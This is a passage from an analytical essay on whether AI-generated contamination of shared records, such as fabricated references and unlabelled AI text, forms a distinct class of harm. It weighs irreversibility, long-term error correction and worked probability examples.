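Tredinnick and Laybats come closest to treating contamination of shared knowledge as a distinct class of harm. They call the recycling of AI output into new AI output "a different order of epistemic challenge" from the problems of social media, because it affects what collective knowledge is and not just how people evaluate it. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh (2025) likewise distinguishes a structural change in how institutions validate knowledge from local errors such as misinformation. Tredinnick and Laybats are writing an editorial, however, and describe their subject as a speculative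 risk, and Singh analyses no new data.

Smuha calls societal harm "sui generis" (of its own kind), but the examples are damage to equality, democracy and the rule of law. If the contamination of records belongs with these, it falls within an existing class of harm. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes "epistemic integrity" as a category of harm that cuts across the others, so it isn't a separate class either.

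Some lists of AI risks already have a separate entry for something like contamination. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists pollution of the information ecosystem separately from spreading false beliefs and from eroding trust in public information. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. Of these experts, 21.6 percent included the risk labelled "loss of consensus reality", which also covers pollution of the information ecosystem, among the three that worried them most. The label suggests that many of them were thinking more about whether people still agree on basic facts than about the state of citation databases. The study used the same five-point severity scale for every risk, so having its own entry gave this one no extra weight.

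Sunstein's irreversibility premium is the best-developed version of the idea that irreversible harms should be given more weight, but he applies it to the environment and public health. Nobody seems to have argued in print for extending it to the contamination of shared knowledge stores.

Sunstein also explains why someone might rely on accurate estimates alone. If irreversibility only makes a harm larger, he writes, a principle about irreversible harm is "not especially distinctive" and belongs within a broader principle about significant or catastrophic harm. He then argues that option value does make it distinctive. Zhang and Zhang are close to relying on accurate estimates alone because they treat information pollution as a standard market failure. Habgood-Coote is also close to this view, but writes about videos.

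### Hard cases

The positions are easier to compare when they give different answers.

| Case | Separate class | Heavier weight | Accurate estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unlabelled AI text | Included, because its provenance is missing | Extra weight for the lost record of who wrote it | Little harm to most readers, more to linguists |
| A flood of labelled AI text | Excluded, because users can recognise it | Little or none, because staff can filter it out | Possibly large, because of the work involved |
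| One false entry in an obscure wiki | Included | Almost none, because so little is at stake | Almost none |
| Deletion of an archive's only copy | Excluded, because nobody added a bad record | Heavy | Heavy, if assessors allow for unknown uses |
| The same contamination from human paper mills | Included | The same as for AI | The same as for AI |

Accurate, unlabelled text can do harm by changing the mix of records. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that AI agents could make shared knowledge more uniform by favouring certain ways of gathering information and framing problems. Zhao and colleagues found a possible example. In papers that contained unmatched references, the genuine references were skewed more towards prominent authors than those in similar papers. Each of these records is sound, so the harm comes from the overall pattern, and how large it is depends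 on who uses the records and for what.

Labelled text isn't contamination, but large amounts of it can still overwhelm people. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted reported incidents into 41 kinds of harm. The only new one was "overburdening ecosystems", in which AI output fills a space meant for human work. Several magazines closed their online submission forms because editors could not keep up with poor AI-written stories. Reliable labels would have made those stories easier to reject, but editors who want to consider AI-assisted work on its merits still have to read it. A separate class for contamination would exclude this harm but include the false wiki entry, which may mislead nobody, so membership in the class is a poor guide to how much a harm matters.

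Defenders of the separate class could answer that it covers the overall practice, not each entry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly says that AI systems together gradually destabilise shared knowledge, though no single one fundamentally undermines it. This answer is sensible, but it makes the class depend on the scale of contamination.

Deleting an archive is a harder case for the view that contamination is a separate class of harm. Readers would know the archive was gone, so its loss would not deceive them as a false record does. But they could no longer use it to check claims or expose false records elsewhere, no copy would replace what they had lost, and nobody could list its future uses. Most of the reasons for treating contamination as a separate class therefore also apply to deletion. A class based on those reasons would cover all serious damage to people's means of checking claims,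 including the loss of records because publishers block web crawlers.

### Does it matter whether AI did it?

For fabricated references, "AI harm" describes the cause and scale of the harm, not a distinct kind of harm. If a paper mill paid people to invent references, and they happened to write the same ones a language model would have produced, databases would create the same entries, the same readers would waste their time, and journals would have to issue the same corrections.

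Some authors argue that AI errors differ in kind from human ones. *GhostCite* (2026) acknowledges that people cited nonexistent sources long before language models, but calls AI fabrication "fundamentally different" because models produce it systematically, by combining names, venues and terms that are likely to occur together. Tredinnick and Laybats argue that human mistakes tend to cancel out, while a model's mistakes are all biased in the same direction and can build up.

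These differences are real, but they concern how many bad records appear and how similar they are. Human errors don't always cancel out either. Thousands of papers reported on the wrong cells because researchers kept sharing the same mislabelled cell lines, and one teenager repeated the same kind of mistake in many Scots Wikipedia articles.

The cause matters more for prevention. An AI company can make its model check references before giving them, which may prevent errors by millions of users at once. That would not stop a paper mill that uses human writers or, as Ma points out, a less reliable model.

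AI contamination does differ in kind from human contamination in one important case, when the text is meant to serve as a sample of human writing. For a linguist who wants such a sample, a page from a human paper mill is a genuine, if peculiar, example, but an AI-written page is not, even if every word is true. The origin of the text is part of the harm in this case.

### Keeping the power to correct mistakes

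The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have made arguments about the distant future that could make contamination of shared knowledge a more serious concern. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without extinction if people became permanently trapped in a bad future. He suggests that once humanity is safe from such risks, it should undertake a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants before doing anything irrevocable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns against lock-in, in which one set of values becomes entrenched for an extremely long time. He favours a society that keeps its options open and can go on improving its moral views.

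Both authors want later generations to be able to find and correct the mistakes of earlier ones, though neither book is about contaminated databases. Finding and correcting mistakes usually takes records. People who want to know whether their grandparents were right to ban a pesticide will need the original studies and a way to tell which of them were actually carried out.

The repository example from the discussion of quasi-option value shows why this might matter so much. In that example, waiting was worth 1.2 + 4.8*q*, where *q* was the chance of learning the answer in time. If unreliable records reduce *q* from 0.9 to 0.6, the value of waiting falls by 1.44, from 5.52 to 4.08. That loss is for a single decision, but the same records may reduce what people can learn in thousands of others, from drug safety to flood defences. While most irreversible harms take away particular options, severe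 contamination would make people worse at choosing among the options they still had.

The possibility of losing the ability to correct serious mistakes is probably the best reason to think contamination is special, but it doesn't require a separate class of harm. MacAskill assesses long-term effects by how significant they are, how long they persist and how likely they would have been to happen anyway. An invented reference to a paper on pottery may persist for centuries, but its significance is close to zero. Losing the ability to correct serious mistakes would score very high on both significance and persistence, so an accurate estimate would already give it enormous weight.

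The long-run argument is easy to misuse because the stakes are so large. If the future may contain trillions of people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of harming all of them can seem to outweigh any present sacrifice. The same reasoning would apply to the risks of precautions, since a repository that rejects too much might lose the one paper that later generations need. People who make the argument should therefore describe a plausible way for contamination to cause a permanent loss.

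Tredinnick and Laybats roughly outline how contamination could become irreversible. As models rework earlier AI output, people find it harder to tell human work from synthetic work, until at some tipping point this becomes practically impossible. Society could perhaps go back to records from before generative AI, but by then it might depend on AI so heavily that going back would itself be catastrophic. They add that there is still time to prevent this. Their account relies partly on the finding that models collapse when they train on their own output, but developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the older data.

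Protecting records too rigidly could also make mistakes harder to correct. MacAskill recognises the paradox that keeping a society open to change may require locking in some of its institutions. On a smaller scale, GenBank's rule that only submitters can approve changes protects the original record but has also slowed the removal of foreign DNA. An archive can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the original and attaching a correction, provided readers see the correction.

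### How much contamination would threaten that power?

Singh proposes treating it as a warning sign when, for a sustained period, the output of new claims grows faster than the capacity to check them. This is worth measuring but can give a false alarm. Suppose a field produces 2,000 papers a year and could check 10,000. If output grows by 500 a year and checking capacity by 100, the field meets Singh's condition, but its output won't exceed its checking capacity for 20 years.

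Another approach is to ask when comparing sources stops working. Suppose people settle a yes-or-no question by consulting three sources and accepting the majority answer. If each source is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3*e*² − 2*e*³.

The table compares this with a case in which, half the time, all three sources have copied their answer from one place.

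| Chance that each source is wrong | Majority wrong, independent sources | Majority wrong, copied half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing independent sources helps as long as each is right more often than not. If each is wrong half the time, comparing them achieves nothing, and above that rate the majority is wrong more often than a single source. Measured rates of fabricated references are far below one half. But when errors are rare, copying between sources does far more damage than a modest rise in the error rate. When sources are wrong 1 percent of the time, copying makes a wrong majority about 17 times as likely. If a civilisation's apparently separate sources all came to depend on a few models or databases, it could therefore lose much of its ability to catch mistakes while most of its records were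 still correct.

Even then, scientists could collect new data from the physical world. They could sequence a turkey again or repeat a drug trial, though repeating all the studies on misidentified cells would cost billions of dollars. Contamination would threaten science as a whole only if it were so widespread that scientists could not tell which results to repeat, or could not afford to repeat enough of them. The audits contain no evidence that contamination is close to that level.

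Historians can't replace contaminated evidence by rerunning a protest or interviewing people who have died. Communities with few records are even more vulnerable. For example, most of the Greenlandic Wikipedia could be unreliable even if nothing unusual had happened to the world's records as a whole.
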